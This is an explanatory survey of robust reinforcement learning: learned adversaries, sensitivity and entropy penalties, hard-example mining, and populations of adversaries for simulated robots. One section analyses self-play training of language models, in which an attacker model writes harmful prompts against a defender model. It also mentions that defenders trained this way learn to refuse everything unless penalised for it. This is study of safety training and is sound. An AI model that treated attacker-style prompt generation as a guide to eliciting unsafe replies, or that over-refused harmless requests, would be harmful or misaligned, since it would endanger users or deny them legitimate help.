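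Uncertain transitions add a second penalty, $\alpha^P_s\,\gamma\,\|v\|\,\|\pi_s\|$. The term $\alpha^P_s$ bounds the errors in the transition probabilities, $\gamma$ is the discount factor, and $v$ lists each state's value, which is the reward the policy can expect from that state on. Since $v$ depends on the policy, the training algorithm has to recompute this penalty as the values change.

*Efficient Policy Iteration for Robust Markov Decision Processes via Regularization* (Kumar, Levy and colleagues, 2022) corrects this result. Derman and colleagues had allowed errors after which the transition probabilities no longer add up to one. If they must still add up to one, the penalty depends on how much the values differ between states rather than on how large they are. Suppose the next state is worth either 100 or 60, and the adversary can change the probabilities by 0.1 in total. It can move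 at most 0.05 of probability from the better state to the worse one, which lowers the policy's expected value by 2 before discounting. If both states were worth 100, the adversary could do no harm.

This gives "sensitivity" a precise meaning for long tasks. A policy is sensitive where landing in a slightly different state would greatly change its future reward, as when a walker is about to fall.

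The equivalence can save much computation. On a 5 × 5 grid world, Derman and colleagues evaluated a policy in 0.02 seconds with the penalty and in 54.8 seconds by solving for the worst case at every step. The two methods gave the same values. However, their guarantee that the penalised calculation converges covers only small errors in the model, and the limit is tighter for longer horizons. With 25 states, $\alpha^P_s$ must be below about 0.022 at a discount factor of 0.9, and below about 0.002 at 0.99.

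### Entropy as a penalty

Many practitioners already use a related regulariser for other reasons. *Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning* adds to the reward a bonus for randomness, measured by the policy's entropy (the average of $-\log \pi(a)$ over its actions). In *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, Eysenbach and Levine (2021) ask which disturbances this bonus protects against.

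For changes to the reward, the maximum-entropy objective provably equals the policy's total reward under the worst reward function in a particular set, if rewards are finite and the policy gives every action some probability. The set depends on the policy, so the adversary can cut the rewards of the actions the policy uses most.

Eysenbach and Levine illustrate this with a single choice between two actions worth 2 and 1. Let the adversary replace these rewards with any $\tilde r_1$ and $\tilde r_2$ that satisfy

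$$e^{2-\tilde r_1} + e^{1-\tilde r_2} \le 2.$$

The original rewards just meet this condition, so the adversary can lower one reward only by raising the other. A policy that always takes the first action has a worst-case reward of about 1.31, an even mix has 1.50, and a policy that takes the first action 73% of the time has 1.62. Adding each policy's entropy to its original expected reward gives 2.00, 2.19 and 2.31. Each total is 0.69 above the policy's worst-case reward, so the two objectives rank the policies identically.

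The result for changed transitions is weaker. It requires positive rewards and transitions with finite entropy, and gives only a lower bound on worst-case performance. To obtain the bound for a given reward, the designer must train the policy on a more pessimistic reward, based on the logarithm of the original plus a bonus for unpredictable transitions. When the set of actions is finite, the range of transitions the bound covers grows with the policy's entropy. Derman and colleagues object that this relation is weak and applies only to specific uncertainty sets. Eysenbach and Levine note that their set differs from the one in H-infinity control, so a maximum-entropy policy may lack the tolerance that the small-gain condition guarantees.

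Their experiments compare the entropy bonus with learned adversaries on the benchmark that Tessler and colleagues used to test their two adversarial methods, where the robots' masses change after training. Averaged over five training runs, policies trained with a large entropy bonus and no adversary did at least about as well as the adversarially trained ones. In another test, they used an algorithm to search for the most damaging way to move the hole in a peg-insertion task. Policies trained with and without the bonus both handled small shifts, but only the one trained with the bonus still succeeded at 1.5 or 2 centimetres.

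Low sensitivity may not be the only reason these policies are robust. In a pushing task, the maximum-entropy policies had learned several routes to the goal, and some stayed open when Eysenbach and Levine added an obstacle. That is more like having an alternative route than reacting less to a disturbance.

Hosseinkhan Boucher, Semeraro and Mathelin (2025) tested the sensitivity view more directly in *Evidence on the Regularisation Properties of Maximum-Entropy Reinforcement Learning*. They trained ten policies at each of five levels of entropy bonus to control chaotic systems, then added noise to the observations. They also measured the size of each network's weights, which limits how fast its output can change with its input. Robustness to noise was related to both the entropy bonus and measures of weight size, as that view predicts. But more entropy helped only up to a point, and in one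 of the two systems the trend then reversed.

Weighting entropy too heavily can even change which policy is optimal. Zhang, Chang and Gao (2025), in *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization*, construct a task in which the first action leads to a good state or a bad one. In the good state, actions between −0.1 and 0.1 earn 1 and all others lose 20. In the bad state, any action between −1 and 1 loses 1. Staying within the narrow band in the good state earns 2 more than acting in the bad state but gives up about 2.3 in entropy, so with an entropy weight of 1 the bad state scores higher on the regularised objective. Soft actor-critic, a maximum-entropy algorithm, also ended up in the bad state, while an algorithm without the entropy objective found the good one. Soft actor-critic also failed to fly a quadrotor with realistic dynamics, where the other algorithm succeeded.

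This is a problem for using entropy in place of an adversary, because Eysenbach and Levine found that robustness needs a relatively large entropy bonus. A bonus that large may not suit tasks that demand precise actions.

### From low sensitivity to low test error

The results so far concern disturbances from a known set. Xu and Mannor link low sensitivity to performance on new data. They call a learning algorithm *robust* if one can divide the space of possible examples into $K$ cells such that any new example has a loss within $\epsilon$ of every training example in its cell. If the loss never exceeds $M$ and the $n$ training examples are independent draws from one distribution, then with probability at least $1-\delta$

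$$\left|\text{test loss} - \text{training loss}\right| \le \epsilon + M\sqrt{\frac{2K\ln 2 + 2\ln(1/\delta)}{n}}.$$

A smoother model has a smaller $\epsilon$ for the same cells. If the loss changes by at most $c$ per unit of distance and no cell is wider than $d$, then $\epsilon$ is at most $cd$. Xu and Mannor prove a similar bound for data from a Markov chain that settles quickly, which is closer to how a robot gathers experience.

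The number of cells is a serious limitation. With 100,000 examples, $M = 1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the second term is 0.04 for 100 cells. The walker's state has 17 numbers, and even splitting each number's range in half produces 131,072 cells. The term is then 1.35, more than the largest possible loss, so the bound is useless. *Robustness Implies Generalization via Data-Dependent Generalization Bounds* (2022) tightens the result, by an exponential factor in its simulations on common datasets.

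Xu and Mannor also prove that an algorithm generalises if and only if it is "weakly robust", meaning that its average loss on almost any large test sample is no higher than its training loss. This is nearly a restatement of generalising. *Gentle Local Robustness implies Generalization* (2024) notes that a model that generalises well need not come from an algorithm that is robust in the stronger sense.

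More importantly, the theorem assumes that test data come from the same distribution as training data, and a slippery floor breaks that assumption. Smoothness still helps if the new condition is close to one the protagonist encountered in training, because the loss can then rise by at most $c$ times the distance. But this $c$ has to measure sensitivity to friction, and training against an adversary that pushes on the feet reduces it only if sensitivity to friction falls along with sensitivity to pushes.

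### Whether a penalty can replace the adversary

People who hold this view accept that, where an exact equivalence holds, a designer could replace the learned adversary with the penalty and avoid the instability of training two learners. The usual reply is that the exact results do not cover a walking robot, which has continuous states, nonlinear dynamics and a long horizon, and for which nobody has a closed-form penalty. The slope of the loss at zero perturbation would be an adequate penalty for very small perturbations, but it does not predict the fall that follows a large push. An adversary can find that fall by pushing harder, and on this account it is searching for the quantity that the penalty would have to express.

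Research on false observations shows how large the gap between a penalty and the true worst case can be. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, study three penalties for robots whose sensor readings an attacker can slightly alter. All three yield upper bounds on the damage rather than equalities. The simplest is

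$$J(\pi) - J(\pi^{\mathrm{wc}}) \le \frac{2R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\ \mathbb{E}\big[D(\pi, \pi^{\mathrm{wc}})\big]$$

where $J$ is the expected return, $\pi^{\mathrm{wc}}$ is the policy as it behaves under the worst false readings, $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward in absolute value, and $D$ measures on a scale from 0 to 1 how much the false readings change the choice of action. At a discount factor of 0.99 the multiplier is 20,000 times $R_{\max}$, but two returns can never differ by more than 200 times $R_{\max}$. The bound is therefore informative only if $D$ averages less than 0.01.

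Because the bounds are so loose, designers usually multiply the penalty by a smaller weight found by trial and error. Andam and colleagues instead adjust the weight during training, raising it when the estimated damage exceeds a tolerance and lowering it otherwise. The table compares the two approaches for the simplest penalty. "Attacked" is the lowest average return under three kinds of learned attack.

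| Robot | Fixed weight, no attack | Fixed weight, attacked | Adjusted weight, no attack | Adjusted weight, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 4903 | 3796 | 4983 | 4802 |
| Hopper | 3555 | 1129 | 2276 | 1074 |
| Walker2d | 6129 | 401 | 5763 | 3866 |

The fixed penalty protected HalfCheetah fairly well and Walker2d hardly at all. Adjusting the weight helped on both, although returns on Walker2d varied widely, but it didn't help on Hopper. The adjustment also restores a small part of the adversarial game, with a single number in place of the adversary, because training alternates between updating the policy to maximise an objective and updating the weight to minimise it.

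Andam and colleagues still used learned adversaries. They tested candidate policies against 40 attackers and discarded the weak ones, then trained 2,328 attackers for each method on each robot to measure how robust the remaining policies were. Training a policy took two to three hours, while training a full set of attackers took about 1,382 hours of processor time. A penalty reduces the computation needed for training, but the designer still needs an adversary to find out whether the penalty worked.

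Andam and colleagues did not train any protagonists against attackers, so their figures cannot show which approach is better. They observe that adding the simplest penalty to attack-driven training has consistently improved robustness in earlier work. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) reports more mixed results for its own adversarial method. Without a penalty, the method was still highly robust on HalfCheetah, but one version lost much of its performance on Ant. If a learned adversary reliably found the worst case, an extra penalty on sensitivity should add little. The drop on Ant suggests that the adversary there missed part of the worst case, or that the penalty also helps in another way, perhaps by stabilising learning.

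## The view that mutual adaptation supplies the right training cases

A fixed penalty on sensitivity stays the same throughout training, while a learned adversary keeps changing as the protagonist improves. Many researchers think this adaptation is the main reason a learned adversary helps. They attribute the benefit to the order and timing of the disturbances as much as to their strength.

### How a weakness becomes training data

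Suppose a half-trained walker tends to trip if something pulls its rear foot back just as the foot leaves the ground.

1. The adversary's early pushes are close to random. A few of them catch the rear foot at that moment and the walker falls. Those pushes earn the adversary more than others, so its policy optimiser makes them more likely.
2. The protagonist's next batch of trajectories therefore contains many stumbles. Some of the protagonist's actions happen to save the walk and others do not. Its own policy optimiser compares them and makes the successful ones more likely.
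3. After several rounds the walker usually recovers. Pulling the rear foot now earns the adversary little, and a push that used to be its second-best option earns more.
4. The adversary shifts to that push, and the next batch contains a different kind of stumble.

The second step matters because a policy optimiser learns only from states that the protagonist visits. A walker with a steady gait seldom stumbles on its own. If it stumbles once in 10,000 steps, a batch of 50,000 steps contains about five stumbles, which is probably too few to learn a recovery from. An adversary that causes a stumble every 100 steps produces 500 in the same batch.

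The outcome of each stumble must also be uncertain. Suppose the reward is 1 for a recovery and 0 for a fall, and the walker recovers with probability $p$. The variance of the reward is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 when $p$ is one half and about 0.01 when $p$ is 0.99 or 0.01. The optimiser compares the rewards of different actions, so it learns little from a push that the walker nearly always or hardly ever recovers from.

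This is a weak point in the argument, because the adversary gets the most reward when $p$ is zero. A zero-sum game doesn't reward it for choosing instructive pushes. It stays near the useful range because its force is limited and it gets only a few rounds of practice before the protagonist's next turn. If either limit fails, the adversary may knock the walker over every time.

Pinto and colleagues trained a pendulum adversary that pushed a fast-moving cart further in its direction of travel, which shows how closely an adversary can fit its opponent. If it had pushed the other way, the protagonist could have steadied the pendulum by slowing down. Pushing forward meant the cart had to speed up instead, and it could then run off the end of its track. An undisturbed protagonist would rarely be moving fast near the end of the track, so it would get little practice at recovering from there. The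 example covers only one finished adversary, so it does not show the adversary moving from one weakness to the next.

Mutual adaptation may also explain why adversarial training raised nominal performance on HalfCheetah and Walker2d, which the comparison between pushes and modelling errors could not explain. A protagonist that trains alone can settle into a mediocre gait and stop visiting the states where it could learn a better one. An adversary keeps knocking it out of that gait. Random pushes would do some of this too, so the higher scores alone do not show that the adversary's adaptation was necessary.

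### Hard-example mining

Pinto and colleagues compare their adversary to *hard-example mining*, a way of choosing training data that Sung and Poggio used for face detectors in the mid-1990s. A detector classifies thousands of small regions in each photograph, and almost all of them are background that is easy to reject. Sung and Poggio started with a small random sample of background regions, trained the detector, added the regions where it raised a false alarm to the training set, and trained it again. Shrivastava, Gupta and Girshick (2016), in *Training Region-based Object Detectors with Online Hard Example Mining*, note that some detectors face as many as 100,000 background regions for each object, so a random sample would be nearly useless.

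Shrivastava and colleagues repeat the selection at every training step. Their network computes a loss for about 4,000 candidate regions from two images, then updates on only 128 high-loss regions. If the detector does badly on one kind of object, its loss on those regions rises until they are selected. Once it has learned them, they drop out. The walker and its adversary go through the same cycle, but here a fixed sorting rule takes the place of the second learner. Shrivastava and colleagues also had to discard overlapping regions, because otherwise one mistake could fill much of the selection.

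An adversary can produce new examples, whereas a sorting rule can only choose among existing ones. In *A-Fast-RCNN*, Wang, Shrivastava and Gupta (2017) trained an adversary to hide parts of objects from a detector by setting about a third of an object's features to zero. They compared it with simpler ways of choosing what to hide. The scores are mean average precision, a standard measure of detection accuracy with a maximum of 100.

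| What the detector trained against | Score |
|---|---|
| Nothing hidden | 57.0 |
| Random parts hidden | 57.3 |
| Most harmful part, found by exhaustive search | 57.7 |
| Learned adversary, frozen | 57.5 |
| Learned adversary, trained jointly | 58.5 |

The last two rows come close to isolating adaptation, because both adversaries have the same design and the same initial training. Wang and colleagues conclude that joint training makes the difference, since the frozen adversary gets no feedback as the detector improves. The exhaustive search result complicates this conclusion a little, because the search also responds to the current detector at every step but beat the frozen adversary by only 0.2. Wang and colleagues note that the search covers a very limited range of occlusions, so perhaps adaptation helps much only when the adversary has many options. The table gives one score per method,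 and a gap of one point is not large.

Generating hard examples was not reliably better than selecting them (mining). The full adversarial method, which also distorted objects, scored 71.4 against 69.9 for mining on one standard dataset, but 69.0 against 69.8 on another. Combining one detector trained by each method worked better than combining two trained by the same method, which suggests that the methods find different weaknesses.

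Training on hard examples can also teach a model the wrong thing. Hiding the wheels of bicycles led one detector to label a wheelchair as a bicycle. The adversary that rotated parts of objects had to stay within 10 degrees, because it could otherwise turn an object upside down, usually the hardest case to recognise. A designer has to rule out disturbances that make the task meaningless, since the adversary is rewarded for these as well as for useful ones.

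Pinto, Davidson and Gupta (2016), in *Supervision via Competition*, tried co-adaptation on a real two-armed robot learning to pick up objects. The robot first learned from random grasps, which counted as successes if a force sensor in the gripper detected an object, but many of these grasps were unstable. An adversary then either shook the gripper, choosing among 15 combinations of position and direction, or used the other arm to try to snatch the object, choosing among 36 grasps. It acted only after a successful grasp, and the grasping and adversary networks both learned from the result. The robot went on to grasp 82% of new objects, compared with 68% without an adversary. Training with an adversary also worked better than using two robots to collect grasps in parallel, so the gain did not come just from having a second robot.

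However, the adversary in this experiment both found weak grasps and changed which grasps counted as successes, since a grasp no longer counted if the adversary shook the object loose. A fixed routine that shook every object in the same way would also make the test stricter, without adapting. Part of the improvement may therefore come from better labels.

### Taking turns on the one-variable system

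We can follow the adaptation exactly in the one-variable system used earlier, $x' = 1.2x + u + w$ with a cost of $x^2 + u^2 - 5w^2$ at each step. The protagonist's policy is $u = -kx$ and the adversary's is $w = \ell x$, with the equilibrium at $k = 0.946$ and $\ell = 0.189$. The players start away from equilibrium and take turns, each computing its exact best response to the other's current policy. *On the Stability and Convergence of Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Hu and Başar, 2020) gives the general formula for the adversary's response.

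When the protagonist's $k$ is fixed, let $Px^2$ be the total cost against the adversary that does most damage. Then $P$ is the smaller solution of

$$P = 1 + k^2 + \frac{5(1.2-k)^2P}{5-P}, \qquad \text{and} \qquad \ell = \frac{(1.2-k)P}{5-P}.$$

When the adversary's $\ell$ is fixed, let $px^2$ be the lowest total cost the protagonist can achieve. Then $p$ is the positive solution of

$$p = 1 - 5\ell^2 + \frac{(1.2+\ell)^2p}{1+p}, \qquad \text{and} \qquad k = \frac{(1.2+\ell)p}{1+p}.$$

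The protagonist begins with no adversary, so $\ell = 0$ and $k = 0.794$. The table shows how the two players adapt from there. Each cost is the total for a run starting at $x = 1$.

| Round | Protagonist's $k$ | Cost with no disturbance | Adversary's best response $\ell$ | Cost against that adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.794 | 1.95 | 0.369 | 2.380 |
| 2 | 1.036 | 2.13 | 0.126 | 2.177 |
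| 3 | 0.900 | 1.99 | 0.226 | 2.149 |
| 4 | 0.970 | 2.05 | 0.172 | 2.139 |
| Equilibrium | 0.946 | 2.03 | 0.189 | 2.135 |

In the first round, the feedback leaves 0.406 of each deviation uncorrected. A push that adds to this remainder does enough damage to justify its penalty, so the adversary pushes with $0.369x$. The protagonist now faces an effective coefficient of 1.569 instead of 1.2, so its best response is to strengthen its feedback to 1.036. That leaves only 0.164 of each deviation, so pushing does less damage and the adversary cuts its coefficient to 0.126. The protagonist then needs less feedback and reduces it to 0.900, which makes a stronger push worthwhile again. The protagonist's distance from the equilibrium value roughly halves each round, from 0.153 to 0.090, 0.046 and 0.024.

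If training had stopped after the protagonist's response to the first adversary, its feedback would have stayed at 1.036, which is too strong. It raises the nominal cost by about 9% over the best possible, compared with 4% at equilibrium, and its worst-case cost in the game is also slightly higher than the equilibrium policy's. This is a small example of the overfitting to a fixed adversary that Pinto and colleagues warn about. The protagonist has prepared for an adversary that pushes with $0.369x$ regardless of the protagonist's feedback, while one that adapted would have pushed less.

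The protagonist's cost against the frozen adversary understates its cost against a new one. Responding to the first adversary lowers the protagonist's cost from 2.380 to 1.944, below the game's equilibrium value of 2.135, but a new adversary then raises it to 2.177. In general, a protagonist's lowest cost against a frozen adversary is at most the equilibrium value, and its cost against a new best-responding adversary is at least that value. The gap between these two costs shrinks as the players approach equilibrium.

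Still, a protagonist that overfits to this adversary can outperform the equilibrium policy in some conditions. If the true coefficient is 1.7, its feedback of 1.036 gives a cost of 3.71, compared with 4.39 for the equilibrium feedback, because the overly strong controller happens to suit a system much less stable than the model. Adaptation brings the protagonist closer to the minimax policy for this game, which may not be the best policy for the conditions it later meets.

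The loop also behaves well here partly because of the numbers chosen. Zhang, Hu and Başar give another one-variable system in which the same alternation can make the system unstable. The step-by-step mechanism explains why the players might correct each other, but does not guarantee that their corrections shrink.

### A safety theorem for language models

The same reasoning has become a formal argument for training language models against learned attackers. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) set up a zero-sum game in which an attacker writes a prompt, a defender replies, and a judge (another trained model) scores the reply. An unsafe reply scores −1 and a safe one scores between 0 and 1, with more helpful replies scoring higher. The defender maximises the score and the attacker minimises it.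 They prove that if the two players are at an equilibrium, the defender's reply to every possible prompt is safe.

The proof is short and works by contradiction.

1. Suppose the players are at an equilibrium, but there is some prompt to which the defender gives an unsafe reply.
2. An attacker could send that prompt every time and hold the defender's score to −1. The equilibrium attacker must do at least as well, so the defender's score at equilibrium can only be −1.
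3. The defender could instead refuse every prompt. A refusal is safe and scores 0, so the defender would gain by switching.
4. At an equilibrium neither player can gain by switching, so the unsafe prompt cannot exist.

This is the minimax bound from the first section with a much larger disturbance set, which includes every possible prompt because the attacker can write any of them. If the theorem's assumptions held, the bound would also cover prompts not seen in training.

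The argument depends heavily on its assumptions, one of which is that refusing always scores at least 0. This gives the defender a safe fallback. In training, however, the defender loses reward for refusing harmless requests, because it would otherwise learn to refuse everything. Liu and colleagues handle this with rules about which policies each player may use, such as one that forbids the defender to refuse harmless requests. They state that the theorem then applies unchanged. But a defender that refuses everything breaks this rule, so the third step needs a different fallback. A defender that answers harmless requests safely and refuses all others would work, if the allowed policies include one. It would have to recognise harmful requests written to look harmless, which is much of what the training is supposed to teach.

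The attacker must also be able to send any prompt. In practice, it is a network that rewrites prompts from a dataset and gets extra reward for keeping the original prompt's harmful or harmless intent. If it cannot produce some dangerous prompt, the second step fails for that prompt.

The judge also has to be right. If it scores a certain kind of harmful reply as safe, training gives the attacker no reward for eliciting such replies and the defender no incentive to avoid them. The theorem then guarantees only that the defender's replies are ones the judge scores as safe.

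Finally, the proof treats the defender's reply to each prompt as fixed, whereas language models usually draw their replies at random. For a random defender, the same argument shows only that the average score on every prompt is at least 0. Suppose the defender replies unsafely with probability $\varepsilon$, and its safe replies to that prompt score $s$ on average. Then

$$-\varepsilon + (1-\varepsilon)s \ge 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \varepsilon \le \frac{s}{1+s}.$$

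If safe replies score 0.2, up to one reply in six could be unsafe without violating the bound. This can happen only on prompts that the equilibrium attacker never sends, which are the ones for which a guarantee would be most useful. On any other prompt, the defender would gain by replacing its unsafe replies with refusals.

Liu and colleagues say that the theorem describes an equilibrium and does not guarantee that training will reach one. They also argue that freezing either player breaks the process needed to get there. The theorem doesn't establish that, because it applies to an equilibrium however the players reached it. It gives a reason to want the equilibrium, but the case for reaching it through co-adaptation rests on the mechanism and on experiments. In their experiments, training reduced one model's rate of harmful replies to a set of disguised harmful requests from 74% to 37%,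 which is still well short of what the theorem guarantees at equilibrium.

### Predictions

If mutual adaptation supplies the right training cases, an adversary that keeps learning should produce a more robust protagonist than a frozen one of the same design. A frozen adversary stops being useful once the protagonist has learned to withstand it, and further training against it risks the kind of overfitting seen in the one-variable system.

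Attacks should also become more varied over training, because the adversary has to look for a new weakness each time the protagonist fixes one. Against a frozen opponent, it can keep using whatever works best. Liu and colleagues found that an attacker trained against a frozen defender used a single tactic in 86% of its attacks, while no tactic exceeded 30% when both learned. Variety may not increase steadily, though. In *AdvEvo-MARL* (2025), which trains attackers and defenders together, it rose overall but not at every stage.

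The prediction that attacks become harder is trickier to test. The attack success rate can fall as the defender improves, even if the attacks are also getting better, so researchers need to try the attacks on a fixed model. In such a test in *CoER* (2026), attackers succeeded more often against an untrained reference model if their training had included earlier versions of both attackers and defenders.

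That result also points to a problem with the mechanism, which assumes that a weakness stays corrected. Once the adversary changes its attack, the protagonist stops practising against the old one and may forget how to handle it. The two learners could then cycle through the same strategies, like rock, paper, scissors players who each respond only to the other's last move. The attacks would look varied over the run even though the protagonist made no lasting progress. Researchers can check for this by testing the final protagonist against adversaries saved from earlier in training.

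*Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) calls co-training a natural extension of work on automated attacks and defences. But comparing an adapting adversary with a frozen one does not fully isolate the effect of adaptation, because the adapting adversary also exposes the protagonist to a wider range of disturbances. A stricter experiment would save every version of the adversary from one training run and train a new protagonist against them in shuffled order. The new protagonist would meet the same adversaries, but they would not be responding to its weaknesses. If it became as robust as the original protagonist, adaptation would have helped only by producing a wider range of disturbances.

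## The view that variety matters more than the worst case

If a new protagonist could learn just as much from old adversaries in shuffled order, the benefit of adversarial training would come from the range of disturbances, and it would matter less whether any of them was the worst possible. Vinitsky and colleagues made the main case for this view in 2020. They found that training against a single adversary did not reliably make simulated robots more robust, and that training against several at once worked better. Domain randomisation, which supplies variety without an adversary, did at least as well as the adversaries on two of their three robots.

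### Why one wind teaches the wrong lesson

Their example of a robot walking east in a wind from the north or the south can be turned into a small game. Suppose the robot can lean north, lean south, or walk slowly and carefully, and earns these rewards:

| Robot's policy | Wind from the north | Wind from the south |
|---|---|---|
| Lean north | 10 | 0 |
| Lean south | 0 | 10 |
| Walk carefully | 7 | 7 |

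A robot trained against an adversary that always blows from the north learns to lean north. The adversary switches to the south on its next turn, the robot's reward drops to 0, and the robot learns to lean south. This cycle can repeat indefinitely. The robot never learns to walk carefully, because leaning earns more reward against either wind alone.

This game has no pure equilibrium, because for any combination of robot policy and wind direction, one of the two players would gain by changing. It does have a mixed equilibrium, in which the adversary picks each side with equal probability before each walk and the robot always walks carefully. Leaning either way then averages 5, while careful walking earns 7. Careful walking stays the best choice as long as the chance of a north wind is between 30% and 70%.

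The usual policy networks cannot learn to be this adversary, because they draw each force from a Gaussian distribution. A Gaussian has a single peak, so it cannot represent a wind that blows strongly from the north or strongly from the south, with nothing in between. The network also draws a new force independently at every step, so the forces largely cancel over time. Over 100 steps, a steady wind of strength 1 adds up to 100, whereas independent draws with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 typically add up to about 10.

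The adversary could add some variety by pushing the robot further in whichever direction it has already drifted, since that direction would vary from walk to walk. But the robot observes the same state as the adversary, so it could still predict each push and lean against it.

### Training against several adversaries

Vinitsky and colleagues' remedy is to give the protagonist $n$ adversaries, each with its own network and its own random starting point. In the notation used earlier, the objective is

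$$\max_{\mu}\ \min_{\nu_1,\dots,\nu_n}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} J(\mu,\nu_i).$$

Training repeats three steps:

1. At the start of each episode, draw one adversary at random, with equal chances, and let it act for the whole episode.
2. When the batch is full, update the protagonist on all the episodes.
3. Update each adversary on only the episodes in which it acted.

Drawing an adversary once per episode provides a disturbance that keeps the same direction throughout, such as a steady wind from one side. If the protagonist starts to overfit to one adversary, another can gain by attacking from a different direction.

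Nothing in the formula rewards variety. Each adversary minimises its own term, so if all of them found the exact worst attack, they could be identical, and the protagonist's best score would be the same as against one adversary. In the wind game, that score is 7 either way. But using several adversaries changes where learning can settle. A careful robot cannot be in equilibrium with a single adversary, because the robot would do better by leaning. If there are three adversaries, and two blow from one side and one from the other, leaning averages at most 6.7, so the careful robot can be in equilibrium with them.

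But if all three blow from the north, the robot leans north, and all three gain by switching to the south. Nothing in the objective makes them differ. Vinitsky and colleagues relied on different starting points and random noise in the updates to do this, and found these sufficient in their experiments.

### Swapping adversaries between training runs

Vinitsky and colleagues checked for overfitting by repeating training from several random seeds and testing each protagonist against adversaries from the other runs. Protagonists trained against a single adversary scored well against that adversary but very badly against those from other runs. Protagonists trained against three adversaries performed well regardless of which run the adversaries came from.

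The failure of the protagonists trained against a single adversary is strong evidence for this view. The borrowed adversaries had the same controls and strength limit as the original, so they belonged to the set of disturbances that a minimax policy is supposed to withstand. They had also learned to beat a different protagonist, which should have made them less dangerous than an adversary trained against the one they faced.

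For the same reason, passing the test is weaker evidence of robustness. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) reports that adversary settings which work against one defence often fail against others. It therefore tests each protagonist against 1,296 learned attackers of one type, 600 of another and 432 of a third. Alternatively, each of the three adversaries may have been weaker because it had less practice. Vinitsky and colleagues acknowledge this, but cite the protagonists' better scores under changed friction and mass as evidence of genuine robustness.

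*Reinforcement Learning* (2026) ran a stricter test in the fighting game Street Fighter by training new opponents to exploit finished policies. Almost all the policies from two-player training, including those from methods that keep a population of opponents, were harder to exploit than one trained in single-player mode. However, no method made its policies safe from exploitation, and the comparison does not separate the effect of having many opponents from the effect of having any.

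### Results under changed friction and mass

Vinitsky and colleagues tested three of the simulated robots from the 2017 experiments. Their validation conditions combined different torso masses and overall friction levels, and they also used these conditions to choose training settings such as the learning rate. The held-out conditions were the eight tests with uneven friction for each robot. The table gives the average reward over ten training runs.

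| Robot and conditions | No adversary | One | Three | Five | Domain randomisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, validation | 1182 | 1094 | 2039 | 2021 | 2662 |
| Hopper, held-out | 472 | 913 | 1598 | 1565 | 1636 |
| HalfCheetah, validation | 5659 | 5593 | 5912 | 6323 | 3864 |
| HalfCheetah, held-out | 5592 | 5664 | 6046 | 6406 | 3656 |
| Ant, validation | 6336 | 6349 | 6432 | 6438 | 6743 |
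| Ant, held-out | 2908 | 3206 | 3272 | 3203 | 3613 |

The Hopper results support the variety view most clearly. Compared with plain training, a single adversary slightly lowered the robot's score on the validation conditions but nearly doubled its held-out score. Three adversaries raised both scores substantially. On HalfCheetah the gains were modest, and on most individual tests they were smaller than the standard deviation. On Ant, one adversary improved the held-out score by about 10%, and five adversaries did no better.

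On Hopper, training against three adversaries and domain randomisation had nearly equal average scores, but their scores on individual tests differed widely. On five of the eight held-out tests, protagonists trained against three adversaries scored between 2080 and 2240, compared with 1560 to 1650 for domain randomisation. On the other three they scored about 600, barely more than the 550 to 560 of plain training, while domain randomisation scored 1660 to 1710. Judged by its worst test, as in the minimax criterion, domain randomisation was much more robust. Three adversaries evidently supplied more variety than one, but not the kind that would have helped on those three tests.

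When Vinitsky and colleagues trained against populations of up to eleven adversaries on Hopper, the held-out score rose up to three adversaries and then roughly declined. They kept total simulated experience the same, so with five adversaries each one learned from only about a fifth of it. They suspect that the protagonist then spends its time exploiting under-trained opponents, but did not show that this caused the decline. *DiffFP* (2025) describes the same difficulty in methods that build up a population of opponents, where a finite training budget means each opponent's training has to stop early and the population fills with under-trained policies.

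### When domain randomisation goes wrong

Domain randomisation had an advantage in these experiments because it trained on the same ranges of mass and friction used for validation. Even so, it scored about a third less than plain training on HalfCheetah, where friction ranged from 0.1 to 0.9 times the standard value. Vinitsky and colleagues found that the policy did well on the most slippery floors and poorly on the others. When they changed the range to 0.5 to 1.5, domain randomisation became the most robust method.

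Vinitsky and colleagues blame the objective, which maximises the average and so can favour a policy like the uneven walker described earlier. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because plain training averaged 5659 on the validation conditions and domain randomisation only 3864, even though domain randomisation was designed to maximise almost exactly that average. Its training failed to find a policy that was better even by its own standard. They accept that optimisation difficulties are partly responsible. The training range may have made these difficulties worse, since every floor in it was more slippery than the standard one, whereas the better range was centred on the standard floor.

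EPOpt, which Rajeswaran and colleagues introduced in 2016, addresses the first of these problems by optimising the conditional value at risk instead of the average. It randomises the environment as usual, but updates the policy using only the environments where it did worst. If the designer draws 100 floors and keeps the worst tenth, the policy learns from only ten. A policy can no longer neglect some floors to excel on others, because it is trained on the floors where it does worst.

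EPOpt combines variety with attention to bad cases and needs no second learner. The designer still has to know what might vary. Liu, Kuang and Wang (2024) note in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Adversarial Perturbations in Action Space* that this can be difficult. EPOpt also discards most of the simulated runs. The worst cases may also resemble one another, as overlapping image regions did in hard-example mining. *Fast and Robust* (2025) takes diversity into account when it chooses which environments to train on. On a simulated pushing task, it matched the best average return of ordinary random sampling in less than half as many training steps. Vinitsky and colleagues suggest a similar approach for populations of adversaries, in which the agent trains only against the strongest few.

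### Was it the number of adversaries or their controls?

People who favour a single adversary can reasonably object that the adversaries in these experiments acted on the robot differently from the one in 2017. The 2017 adversary pushed on the body from outside, whereas Vinitsky and colleagues' adversaries could only alter the motor commands, by up to a quarter of the robot's own maximum. A motor at a joint pushes one part of the body against another, so while Hopper is in the air, no motor command can change the path of its centre of mass, but an outside push on the foot can. Vinitsky and colleagues suggest that the carefully placed forces used in 2017 may explain why a single adversary worked better there.

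If that is right, their single adversary may have failed because it had poor controls, and the extra adversaries may have made up for this. Comparing a population of adversaries that use the 2017 forces with one such adversary, under the same training budget, would settle the question.

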